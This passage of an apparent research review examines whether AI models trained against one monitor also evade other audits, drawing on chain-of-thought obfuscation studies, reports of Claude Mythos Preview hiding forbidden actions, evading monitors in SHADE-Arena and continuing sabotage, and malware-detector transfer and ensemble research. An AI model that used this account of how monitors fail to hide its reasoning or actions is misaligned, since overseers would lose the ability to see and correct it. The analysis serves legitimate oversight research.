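Anwar and colleagues' remedy is to add the information estimate to the reward, which requires no labels showing which answers are cheats. With the monitor's verdict still in the reward, this kept monitor accuracy high on the programming and mathematics problems, close to what they achieved by rewarding the model directly whenever the monitor reached the right verdict. Cheating disappeared on the programming problems and never became common on the mathematics problems. On the Lean task, the remedy reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The information estimate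 hardly tracked monitor accuracy on the Lean task in any of the runs, so the theory explains that task less well.

They also had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how completely the final models' reasoning accounted for their answers, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
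| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The reasoning scored highest on each task when the remedy was used. But on programming and mathematics, it also scored higher after training against the monitor than after training on the task alone, even though the monitor had become less accurate. The reasoning was rated as very easy to follow throughout, with scores near the maximum. Reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor even when it reads well and looks thorough.

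A model might earn the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. This raised the information estimate only modestly, because repeating an answer earns little reward when the other 15 attempts reach the same answer.

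A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), applied the information reward as a separate stage after other training. Monitorability improved in all three damaged models tested, only one of which had been damaged by training against a monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra stage also helped probes predict unsafe responses. This suggests that a remedy aimed at the text can help white-box audits too.

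### A response to a detector, or a side effect?

A model's reasoning can become less useful to a monitor because training rewarded the model for getting past a detector, or because training changed the model in other ways. Both leave a developer less able to see what the model is doing. But only the first case can show whether evasion of one detector carries over to another, because in the second the model wasn't trained to evade any detector.

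The mathematics and Lean runs under task reward alone are examples of side effects. Another comes from Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, who compared two runs in which a model learned to reward hack. The model's reasoning matched what it did in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. Cundy and Gleave had found that a strong KL penalty kept a model honest, so the same safeguard can have opposite effects. One possible reason is that the penalty counts changes throughout the text, so a model can keep the total low by leaving its long, innocent reasoning close to the original and changing only the few lines that carry the hack. Two runs are too few to establish this.

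In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, though nothing had scored the reasoning. The penalty came from a detector, so this is evidence that training against an audit of outputs can also hide behaviour from an audit of reasoning. This plausibly happens because the same weights produce both texts, and a habit learned in one spreads to the other. In a comment on the note, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the cheat was easy enough to need little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn very specific habits.

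This kind of spillover may matter more than the accidental exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research believes that Anthropic's models reveal noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but he does not think the accidental exposures are the main cause. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, with no sharp separation between the two, so training that polishes answers can also polish reasoning.

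Models can also inherit these habits. Anthropic begins training its models' behaviour with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some models further back had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model can therefore carry the effects of a detector that wasn't used in its own training, which makes it hard in practice to tell whether a habit is a response to a detector or a side effect of training.

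Greater ability alone may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from the two together that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that tests of models before release suggest the same.

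When a new model's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's, a leak in its training is only one of several possible causes. Comparing the two releases can't distinguish between these causes.

### What other audits of the exposed models found

Both developers mainly checked the reasoning, because the graders had seen it. OpenAI's monitorability score relies on a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Another measure, which OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 Thinking, also relies on such a monitor and tests whether a model can steer its reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models almost always fail at this. That is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but a model that can't suppress a topic on request might still no longer mention it by default.

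Anthropic gave Mythos Preview secret side tasks in a test called SHADE-Arena. In attempts with long chains of thought, the model completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A second, similar test showed no clear change from Opus. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

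In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, and cited SHADE-Arena as evidence. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and that alone could produce a rise from 0% to 3.8%.

Some audits used activations, which the graders never saw. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally took forbidden steps to finish a task and then obscured what they had done. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even when the reasoning and outputs left the model's intentions unclear. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that interpretability tools indicated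 the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-testing transcripts without writing this in its reasoning.

These white-box tools still found things that were missing from the reasoning. We would expect this if exposure had changed the reasoning text but not the activations, but also if it had no effect, since models left things out of their reasoning long before these incidents. To measure transfer, we would need to know how often the same tools succeeded on a version of Mythos Preview whose reasoning no grader had seen, and Anthropic has not reported training one.

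Comparing exposed models does not supply the missing evidence. An outside partner of Anthropic's tested whether models would continue AI research that earlier steps had quietly sabotaged. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 12% of the time and a later version 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were also much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. It had more exposure than Opus 4.6 (5.1% of episodes against 0.2%), so the results are consistent with exposure doing harm, but the difference in ability could explain them equally well. In these cases the reasoning was apparently more candid than the output, which is the opposite of what one would fear from graders that punish candid reasoning.

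Outside review has added little on this question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's document and did not test the models.

OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but the monitorability score didn't change, so the comparison gives no usable figure for transfer to other audits. Running probes or training-based audits on both versions could still reveal a difference that the score missed.

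## Does malware that evades one detector evade others?

Malware researchers can make the comparison that Anthropic has not reported for Mythos Preview. They take malicious programs that several detectors catch, alter them until one detector misses them, and test the other detectors on the altered versions. The other detectors' results on the original programs provide the "before" figure. In published results, the share of altered programs that also evade the other detectors ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on which detectors the researchers compared and how they altered the programs.

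### Ways of detecting malware

Signatures, the patterns that antivirus products take from known malware, are quick to check but may not match a new variant of the same program. Learned classifiers weigh many features of a file, so they can catch programs that no analyst has seen. Both methods are static, meaning neither runs the program. Dynamic detectors run it in isolation, or simulate running it, and record what it does. This takes longer, and some malware checks whether it is in a monitored environment, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out.

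### What the studies measured

The usual measure of transfer is the share of samples altered to evade detector A that detector B also misses. That share means little unless B detects the original samples. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, tested altered Android malware on 60 antivirus products and reported that it evaded 36.69 of them on average. But the unaltered malware evaded an average of 26.31, so the alteration got it past only about ten more products.

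The products' average detection rate fell from 56% to 39%, while the rate for the classifier that Sun and colleagues mainly targeted fell from 97% to 14%. Dividing the first fall by the second gives a transfer of about 0.2. The effect varied widely between products, with five unaffected and others losing most of their ability to detect the samples.

#### From 2018 to 2021

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, found almost no transfer between two copies of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The copies had the same design but different training sets, one of 12.5 million files and the other of 900,000. At most 2 of 400 samples altered to evade one copy evaded the other. It is unclear whether all 400 had evaded the first copy. But even if only 15% had, which was the lowest peak success rate for these methods against either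 copy, the transfer rate would be about 3%. The paper tested only samples altered in a single step and left more refined alterations to later work.

Song, Li and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *MAB-MALWARE*, using two classifiers that seem to have much less in common. One was MalConv again, and the other was EMBER, a set of decision trees that uses about 2,350 measurements of a file instead of its raw bytes. More than 80% of the samples altered to evade one also evaded the other.

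Transfer between these classifiers and the file-reading parts of three commercial antivirus products was below 7%. Among the products, transfer was higher for one pair than for the others. Song and colleagues attribute this to both products in the pair using machine learning and relying on a particular feature of the file. But their analysis indicates that all three products rely on that feature, so the feature can't explain why transfer was higher for this pair.

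Sun and colleagues compared three classifiers that use the same kind of features from Android apps. LightGBM and the random forest combine many decision trees, while the support vector machine (SVM) adds up weighted features. The SVM missed every altered sample, whichever classifier the sample was meant to evade. Samples altered to evade the SVM transferred poorly, and the random forest caught 84% of them.

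#### The largest measurement so far

These older studies each compared only a few learned classifiers. In *REPLICANT*, published in August, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared seven Android classifiers, each trained on three sets of features and in two different years, which gave 1,764 pairings of a source detector with a target. For each set of features, they used only malware that every classifier had caught before they altered it, so any later miss was a new failure.

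On average, 43.3% of the samples altered to evade a source detector also evaded the target detector. The table lists this study's results alongside the earlier ones.

| Year | Detector the sample was altered to evade | Detector tested afterwards | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MalConv | MalConv with other training data | At most 2 of 400 |
| 2020 | EMBER or MalConv | The other of the two | Over 80% |
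| 2020 | Learned classifier or commercial product | One of the other kind | Under 7% |
| 2021 | LightGBM or random forest | SVM | 100% |
| 2021 | SVM | Random forest | 16% |
| 2026 | Android classifier | Same design and features, other training data | 59.4% |
| 2026 | Android classifier | Different design, same features | 44.7% |
| 2026 | Android classifier | Same design, different features | 42.5% |
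| 2026 | Android classifier | Design, features and training year all different | 41.3% |

The 2026 figures are the best guide to learned classifiers that read files, and they show partial transfer. The target missed about 60% of the altered samples when it shared the first detector's design and features, and about 40% when everything differed.

McFadden and colleagues also tested whether a strategy for evading detectors transfers better than the altered samples it produces. They trained a program to choose alterations against a source detector, then ran it against a target detector, allowing up to 20 versions of each sample and giving it feedback on whether each was caught. The program evaded the target 96.6% of the time when the two detectors had the same design and features, and 73.0% when everything differed.

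Much of that success comes from repeated attempts. Random alterations, also with 20 attempts, succeeded 59.4% of the time across all pairings, compared with 43.3% for samples that the trained program had prepared against a source detector and could submit to the target only once.

### Do detectors fail together because they rely on the same features?

Sun and colleagues argue that whether malware that evades one detector also evades another depends on how much the two detectors rely on the same features. As a made-up example, suppose three detectors score a file on three features, each with a strength from 0 to 1. Each detector multiplies the strengths by its own weights, adds up the results, and flags the file if the total is at least 5. The original file has all three features at full strength, and each detector's weights sum to 10, so every detector gives it a score of 10. Someone then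 alters the file to evade detector A by reducing features 1 and 2, which A weights most heavily, to a strength of 0.2.

| Detector | Weights on features 1, 2 and 3 | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 1 | 10 | 2.8 | Missed |
| B | 4, 5, 1 | 10 | 2.8 | Missed |
| C | 1, 1, 8 | 10 | 8.4 | Caught |

B misses the file because it gives most of its weight to the same two features as A. C relies mainly on feature 3, which stayed the same, so its score hardly changes. The file would evade B even if A and B were built differently, as long as they responded to the same features.

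The attacker must also be able to change the shared features without breaking the program. If feature 2 has to stay as it is, A's score can't fall below 5 unless feature 3 changes too, so there may be no successful evasion to transfer.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea by estimating how much each feature could push a classifier's verdict towards "malicious" or "harmless", then comparing these estimates between classifiers. Evasion generally transferred more between classifiers with more similar estimates. They attribute the one exception to the random forest's reliance on features that could not be altered. The result is suggestive but not a strong test, because they compared only three classifiers, all of which read the same kind of features.

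#### Different designs with high transfer

The 2020 result may still fit this account, even though EMBER and MalConv differ in both inputs and design, because their inputs come from the same file. EMBER's measurements include counts of each byte value, and MalConv reads those bytes directly. Song and colleagues concluded that both classifiers were sensitive to broad changes in the make-up of a file's data but were hardly affected by very small changes.

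By contrast, small changes to specific details were often enough to evade the commercial products. This suggests that they relied on different features, which would explain the low transfer. However, this explanation came after the result, and Song and colleagues did not measure how much the detectors' features overlapped. Their experiment is consistent with the explanation but does not really test it.

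Their method of preparing samples may also have lowered transfer. They removed alterations that were not needed to evade the chosen detector, including any that might have helped against another. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues, who made many alterations to each sample, saw a larger effect on commercial products. The two studies also used different products and different kinds of malware.

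#### The same design with almost no transfer

The 2018 result is harder to explain, because two copies of MalConv read the same bytes in the same way and would be expected to rely on similar features. But training data can change what a network learns, and Suciu and colleagues noticed that one copy gave little weight to some of the parts of a file that they altered. They also calculated their alterations from the internal workings of a single copy, so the alterations may exploit quirks of that copy instead of features that both copies use. Song and colleagues used only the detectors' verdicts, so their successful alterations may have been less specific to one detector.

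Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that refining alterations made them transfer slightly worse. Alterations made in a single step to fool a neural network also fooled a random forest up to 52.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for alterations refined over ten steps. They suggest that the refined versions fitted the neural network too closely.

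This is weak evidence. The attack altered lists of 30 numbers that describe files, rather than altering working programs. Every wrong answer counted as a success, even though the random forest was already wrong on about 12% of unaltered files. The neural network had also been trained to imitate the random forest, which would make attacks transfer more easily between them.

#### Some detectors are easier to fool

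Feature overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the original file may also score only slightly above a detector's threshold. In the made-up example, if detector C flagged only files that scored at least 9, it would still catch the original but miss the altered version, which scores 8.4, even though C shares hardly any of A's important features.

Sun and colleagues made 75 changes to one malicious app to help it evade LightGBM, but LightGBM still detected it. The SVM missed the same app after 13 to 16 of those changes. Changes designed to evade one detector can therefore fail against it but work against another.

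At the other extreme, one detector in the study by McFadden and colleagues missed only 4.2% of the altered samples when its design, features and training year all differed from the source's, compared with the average of 41.3%. Unlike the other six, this detector learned through reinforcement learning, and McFadden and colleagues think that it separates malicious from harmless apps in an unusual way. It was also the hardest to evade directly, so its low miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that it relied on different features.

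Their averages only partly support the overlap account. Changing the features lowered transfer by about 17 points, and changing the design lowered it by about 15. If shared features were all that mattered, design should have made little difference. But two detectors with the same list of features can give them different weights, and none of the three feature sets was fully separate. The smallest, with 379 features, is a subset of a much larger one, so some alterations made against a detector with the larger set had no effect on one that used the smaller set.

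*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a deployed detector that used a secret key to transform each file before reading it, so that it no longer responded to the same patterns as the public version. Malware that evaded the public version was then significantly less likely to evade the deployed one. The defence would not stop an attacker who had full access to the system or could make enough attempts to evade it.

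Feature overlap explains much of the pattern but does not predict the amount of transfer well. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) cites an investigation that found that transfer varied substantially across models and datasets. The amount measured between one pair of detectors therefore does not reliably predict the amount between another pair.

### Malware that every product missed

Experiments with altered samples may not reflect what real malware writers achieve. The *EMBER2024* dataset (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed when the files were first submitted to a shared scanning service. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when it was scanned again a month or more later.

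Joyce and colleagues then trained a new classifier and tested it on these files mixed with 303,000 harmless ones. It scored 0.57 on a measure that combines how many malicious files a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.02 on this mixture.

The same classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set, but half of those files were malicious, which makes a high score much easier. A fairer comparison is its score of 0.90 on malware from families absent from its training data, mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. The files that every product had missed were therefore unusually hard for this classifier, even though it wasn't used to select them. The classifier's age can't be the main reason, because many of those files came from the same weeks as its training data.

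This is good evidence that malware detectors share blind spots, but it doesn't measure whether changing a file to evade one detector also helps it evade others. Nobody knows which detector, if any, the writers of these files were trying to evade, and there are no earlier versions to compare the files with. The classifier was also not fully independent of the products, because it was trained on labels based on their verdicts. The products are not independent of one another either, since some share data or license the same technology.

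The dataset could also understate the problem. If every product still missed a malicious file on the later scan, Joyce and colleagues would have labelled it harmless. The most successful evasive malware may therefore be missing from the test or counted as harmless.

### From reading the file to watching the program

All the transfer rates in the table are for detectors that read files. Transfer would probably be lower to a detector that watches the program run (dynamic detection), because researchers usually alter parts of a file that don't affect what the program does. Sun and colleagues say that dynamic detection should still expose their samples, but they did not test this.

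In a small test, Song and colleagues altered 30 samples of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, until the samples got past the file-reading parts of their three commercial products. When they ran the samples, two products blocked them, but the third let all 30 encrypt the files. An online version of the third product detected every one.

The third product's failure counts as complete transfer from file reading to behaviour only if its behaviour monitor would have stopped the same ransomware before it was altered. Song and colleagues do not report whether it would have.

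In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) built a detector that checks a program against signatures, then applies learned classifiers, and finally simulates running the program if it has passed both. The detector resisted altered files better than the alternatives, but not because of the simulation. Some signatures that had not matched the original files matched traces left by the alterations. In these cases, evading one detector made another more likely to catch the program.

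The part that examined behaviour did worse than expected. Ponte and colleagues found that some alterations slightly changed the record of what a program did as it ran, which made the learned classifier rate the program as less suspicious even though it still worked. Alterations that keep the harmful behaviour intact can therefore still affect a detector that examines behaviour.

This is too little evidence to estimate how often malware that evades detectors that read files also evades dynamic detectors, which watch how a program behaves. Ponte and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had previously investigated how altered files fare against a complete system of this kind. The larger 2026 study by McFadden and colleagues included no dynamic detectors.

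### What this suggests about audits of language models

Two detectors can look very different and still miss the same cases. EMBER and MalConv had different designs and inputs, yet most evasions of one also worked on the other. Two language model judges from different companies may likewise respond to the same wording. This fits the results of Wong and colleagues, who trained a model against one judge and found that three others also became much less accurate. A difference in design is not enough to show that judges are independent, so a developer would have to measure which bad outputs each judge misses before and after training.

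The malware studies also show why a low detection rate after training may be due more to a weak detector than to transfer. If an auditor's probe is as fragile as the SVM, many kinds of training could make it fail, including training unrelated to evasion.

Evading one detector can make a language model easier to detect in other ways, as it did with some signatures. When Cundy and Gleave weakened the KL penalty too far, their model evaded the probe, but its answers became so repetitive that a reader would have noticed. A detector that checks for such side effects could catch a model more easily after the model is trained against a different detector.

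The malware success rates with 20 attempts would overstate the danger to a held-out detector, because training against a different detector gives the model no information about it. The 43.3% rate for samples that had only one try is a closer match. But if a developer keeps changing the training until the held-out detector stops flagging the model, each check works rather like another attempt.

Even the 43.3% is not an estimate for language models. Researchers can compare altered malware with the original program, but training changes the model that writes all the outputs, so an auditor has no original and altered versions of the same output to compare unless someone constructs them.

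The types of malware detector don't correspond neatly to the types of AI audit either. A probe is not much like a file reader, because a model has activations only while it is running. Observing what a program does is closest to a black-box audit, and malware detection has no real equivalent of an audit that retrains a model to bring out a hidden ability. So even if malware that evades one file reader usually evades another, that is little evidence about whether a model that has learned to satisfy a judge of its outputs will also get past a probe.

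Finally, a program can contain material that never affects its behaviour, so people expect behaviour monitors to catch malware that fools file readers. Language models have no known counterpart to this separation between content and behaviour. In the experiment by Marks, Drori and colleagues, a penalty on a model's output also removed admissions of cheating from its reasoning. Transfer between different types of audit could therefore be higher for language models than the malware comparison suggests, and only experiments on language models can show how much higher.

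## Do several detectors together catch what one misses?

A defender who doesn't know which detector a model or a malware writer has learned to evade can run several at once. How much this helps depends on how often the detectors miss the same cases and on the rule for combining their results.

### Three ways to combine verdicts

An ensemble can flag a case if any detector flags it, if most do, or only if all do. Take three detectors that each miss 20% of bad cases and wrongly flag 1% of innocent ones, and suppose that their errors are independent. If a single flag is enough, the ensemble misses a bad case only when all three detectors miss it, which has a probability of

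0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. It wrongly flags an innocent case unless all three clear it, so its false positive rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The other rules give fewer false alarms but miss more:

| Rule | Bad cases missed | Innocent cases flagged | Bad cases missed if one detector catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags | 0.8% | 3% | 4% |
| At least two flag | 10.4% | 0.03% | 36% |
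| All three flag | 48.8% | 0.0001% | 100% |

The last column shows a model that evades one detector completely, but whose evasion doesn't transfer to the other two. The majority rule still catches far fewer cases, because both remaining detectors now have to flag a case.

The 0.8% also depends on the detectors making independent errors. Out of 1,000 bad cases, detector A misses 200. If errors are independent, B catches 160 of those and C catches 32 of the remaining 40, which leaves 8. But if whatever made A miss the 200 also makes B and C miss them, all 200 get through. The ensemble then misses 20% under every rule, the same as A alone.

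Transfer moves a defender from 0.8% towards 20%. Training against A can push the figure higher still, because A's own misses rise too. Suppose that training cuts A's detection rate from 80% to 5%. The share of bad cases that get past all three detectors is then:

| Transfer from A to B and C | B and C each catch | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if misses overlap fully |
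|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 31% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 86% | 95% |

Testing detectors in pairs doesn't show how often all of them miss the same case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, shows that the same pairwise results can occur with different rates of joint failure. In the example where each of three detectors misses 20% of bad cases, the share missed by all three could be anywhere from 0 to 4%, even if errors were uncorrelated in every pair.

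### Three malware detectors with little in common

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble of three very different detectors. The first is MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. The second is a random forest that uses some of the EMBER measurements. The third, ssdeep, makes a short fingerprint of each chunk of a file and compares the result with a database of known files.

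They altered Windows programs to evade one detector at a time, then ran all three on the results. The true positive rates before and after were:

| Detector the files were altered to evade | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

Transfer was at most 0.12 in five of the six pairs. It was 0.3 from the random forest to ssdeep, but that ratio is unreliable because the random forest's own rate had fallen by only 14 points. The starting rates differ between rows because the software that altered the files failed on many of them, so each row covers a different set of files.

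Song and colleagues had found that evasion often transferred between MalConv and a classifier that used EMBER measurements. The two studies altered files in different ways, and Salman and colleagues also excluded file headers from both detectors' inputs. The same two kinds of detector can therefore look nearly independent in one experiment and closely linked in another.

The starting score for ssdeep was perfect because its database contained the original test files. The experiment therefore measured whether an altered file still resembled its original. Against previously unseen malware, ssdeep would do much worse, and so would an ensemble that relied on it.

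#### What each rule did

To test the combining rules, Salman and colleagues used the 606 malicious and 101 harmless files that the software had managed to process for all three detectors. They had also altered the harmless files, to make the targeted detector flag them. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate:

| Rule | Unaltered files | Altered against MalConv | Altered against the random forest |
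|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags | 100%, 40% | 99%, 95% | 99.8%, 96% |
| At least two flag | 94%, 1% | 76%, 63% | 95%, 21% |
| All three flag | 54%, 0% | 24%, 7% | 53%, 2% |

The first rule caught nearly everything, but it raised too many false alarms to be usable, even on unaltered files. Because it acts on any single flag, one poor detector is enough to make it unusable. Most of the false alarms came from the random forest, which by itself flagged 37% of the harmless files in this set.

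The majority rule's poor result in the middle column matters less in practice, because a malware writer has little reason to make harmless programs look malicious. A defender would more often face altered malware among ordinary harmless files. In that setting, the majority rule caught 76% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless files, which makes it a useful detector. MalConv alone caught only 40% of the same altered malware.

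Transfer was also higher in this smaller set. Altering the files to evade MalConv lowered its detection rate by 36 percentage points and the random forest's by 11, a transfer of 0.3 compared with 0.08 in the larger set.

The published ensemble results for files altered against ssdeep are best ignored because they contradict the results for the individual detectors. On its own, ssdeep flagged 63 of the 606 malicious files, but the rule requiring all three detectors to agree reportedly flagged 292, even though it can't flag a file that ssdeep missed.

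Salman and colleagues recommend the majority rule. They also submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products. Fewer products flagged the altered malware, but in most cases more than half still did.

They also argue that evading several detectors at once would take heavier changes, which are easy to notice. A classifier trained to recognise files altered to evade ssdeep caught all 20 of the most heavily altered files, with one false alarm among 20 originals. On the 20 least altered files, it did little better than guessing. But nobody in this study tried to evade several detectors at once, so the argument remains a prediction.

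### When the attacker targets the whole ensemble

Li and Li (2020) tried this in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*. They hardened neural networks that detect Android malware by adding altered malware to the training data. They compared a plain network, a single hardened network, an ensemble of five networks hardened together, and a second ensemble whose members trained on different kinds of alteration to make them more diverse.

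They tested each on 800 malicious apps from an older dataset and 800 from a newer one, using 26 methods of evasion. The table gives the share of apps detected in the older and then the newer dataset, for unaltered apps and three of the methods:

| Apps | Plain network | One hardened network | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97%, 98% | 98%, 99% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 98% |
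| Altered to evade other detectors | 23%, 3% | 94%, 86% | 97%, 94% | 97%, 97% |
| Altered to resemble harmless apps | 11%, 0% | 80%, 23% | 83%, 49% | 78%, 46% |
| Altered to evade this detector by the strongest mix of methods | 0%, 1% | 63%, 19% | 36%, 37% | 51%, 30% |

Hardening helped a great deal. On the older dataset, each of the three hardened detectors caught at least 88% of altered malware under at least 18 of the 26 alteration methods. Combining networks was less reliable. Against the strongest mix of methods, the single hardened network beat both ensembles on the older dataset but lost to both on the newer one. Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members each resist evasion on their own, and may not help otherwise.

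Hardening also raised false positive rates, from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 5.0% on the older dataset and from 0.5% to between 2.1% and 4.3% on the newer one. The ordinary ensemble had the highest rate on both datasets.

The attempt to make the second ensemble more diverse may have failed. On altered malware, the average correlation between its members' scores was 0.56 with one evasion method and 0.39 with the other, compared with 0.40 and 0.18 for the ordinary ensemble. The networks in both ensembles read the same 10,000 features, whereas Salman and colleagues combined detectors that read files in different ways.

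Li and Li also used VirusTotal, with a less reassuring result. About 99% of the original malware was flagged by at least 24 products, but most of the versions altered against the diversified ensemble were flagged by fewer than 25. A majority rule would pass most of these altered apps, while a rule requiring only one flag would still catch all of them. However, some of the altered apps may no longer have been dangerous, since only three of the eight that the researchers tried in an emulator ran.

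### Disagreement as a sign of evasion

When detectors split evenly on a file, the file is probably unlike their training data. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, used this to recognise evasion. Their detector for malicious PDF files was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each built from random selections of features and training files. Normally, a file counts as malicious if more than half the trees vote that way. They added a third outcome, "uncertain", for files that received between 25% and 75% of the votes for malicious, so that someone could examine them more closely.

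In one test with 100 malicious files altered to evade detection, the ordinary rule passed 84 as harmless. When files could also be labelled uncertain, only 7 passed and 92 were labelled uncertain. Fewer than 0.5% of nearly 100,000 harmless files from a real network were uncertain, so they would add little work. The method did worse against alterations made with full knowledge of the detector, passing 33 of 100 files.

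They also tested the forest on 20 families of Android malware, each time leaving the tested family out of the training data. On average, the forest marked 83% of a family as malicious or uncertain, while an existing detector marked 51% as malicious. Part of that gain came from flagging more apps of every kind, since the forest also marked about 5% of harmless apps, compared with 1% for the existing detector.

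The approach fails when all the trees make the same mistake. In one test, the malicious content sat where none of the detector's 202 features could register it, and more than three quarters of the trees voted "harmless" on 81 of 100 files. Every tree voted "malicious" when given the hidden content on its own, so the trees missed it in the files because the features didn't capture it.

Smutz and Stavrou also compared two ways of making detectors differ, using ensembles of 100 simpler classifiers. When each classifier was trained on a different sample of the data but used every feature, the ensemble caught none of the evasive files. When each used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble marked 99 of 100 evasive files as malicious or uncertain in one test and 92 of 100 in another. Raising the share of features to 12.5% cut these counts to 5 and 1, so the benefit depends on careful tuning.

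Disagreement is also less useful if an attacker can make the whole ensemble give the wrong answer. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) found in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that ensembles of decision trees were extremely susceptible to evasion on a digit-recognition task, although retraining on evasive examples helped.

### How often AI monitors make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors even when different companies make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

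9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Many of the items are ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct is the one most of 100 people chose. But Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty between items explain at most about a third of the loss.

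Probes might be more independent, because two models can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by having pairs of open models judge the same claims and comparing their stated answers with probes on their activations. After adjustment for how readily each method accepted claims, the two models' answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, and the two probes jointly accepted 9.1%.

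The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because they failed on different claims. Their errors had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for stated answers. When the better probe of a pair was wrong, the other disagreed only about 40% of the time. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point.

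Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two detectors fail together. If each misses 20% of bad cases, it reduces to

0.04 + 0.16 × correlation

At a correlation of 0.28, both miss about 8.5% of bad cases, more than double the 4% expected from independent errors.

They also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which would help when every detector agrees. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses the error if both models get both claims wrong, because their answers are then consistent, as correct answers would be.

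Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often even when both were wrong. The results in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) are somewhat less worrying. Among 24 models that looked for deliberate flaws in code, the more skilled ones agreed more, but mainly because they found the same real flaws. The correlation between their remaining errors hardly changed with skill.

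The weak monitors disagreed largely because they made different mistakes, so choosing monitors that disagree can mean choosing bad ones. No panel that Jha selected beat the best single monitor on new data. Those panels averaged their members' scores, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from acting whenever at least one monitor raises a flag.

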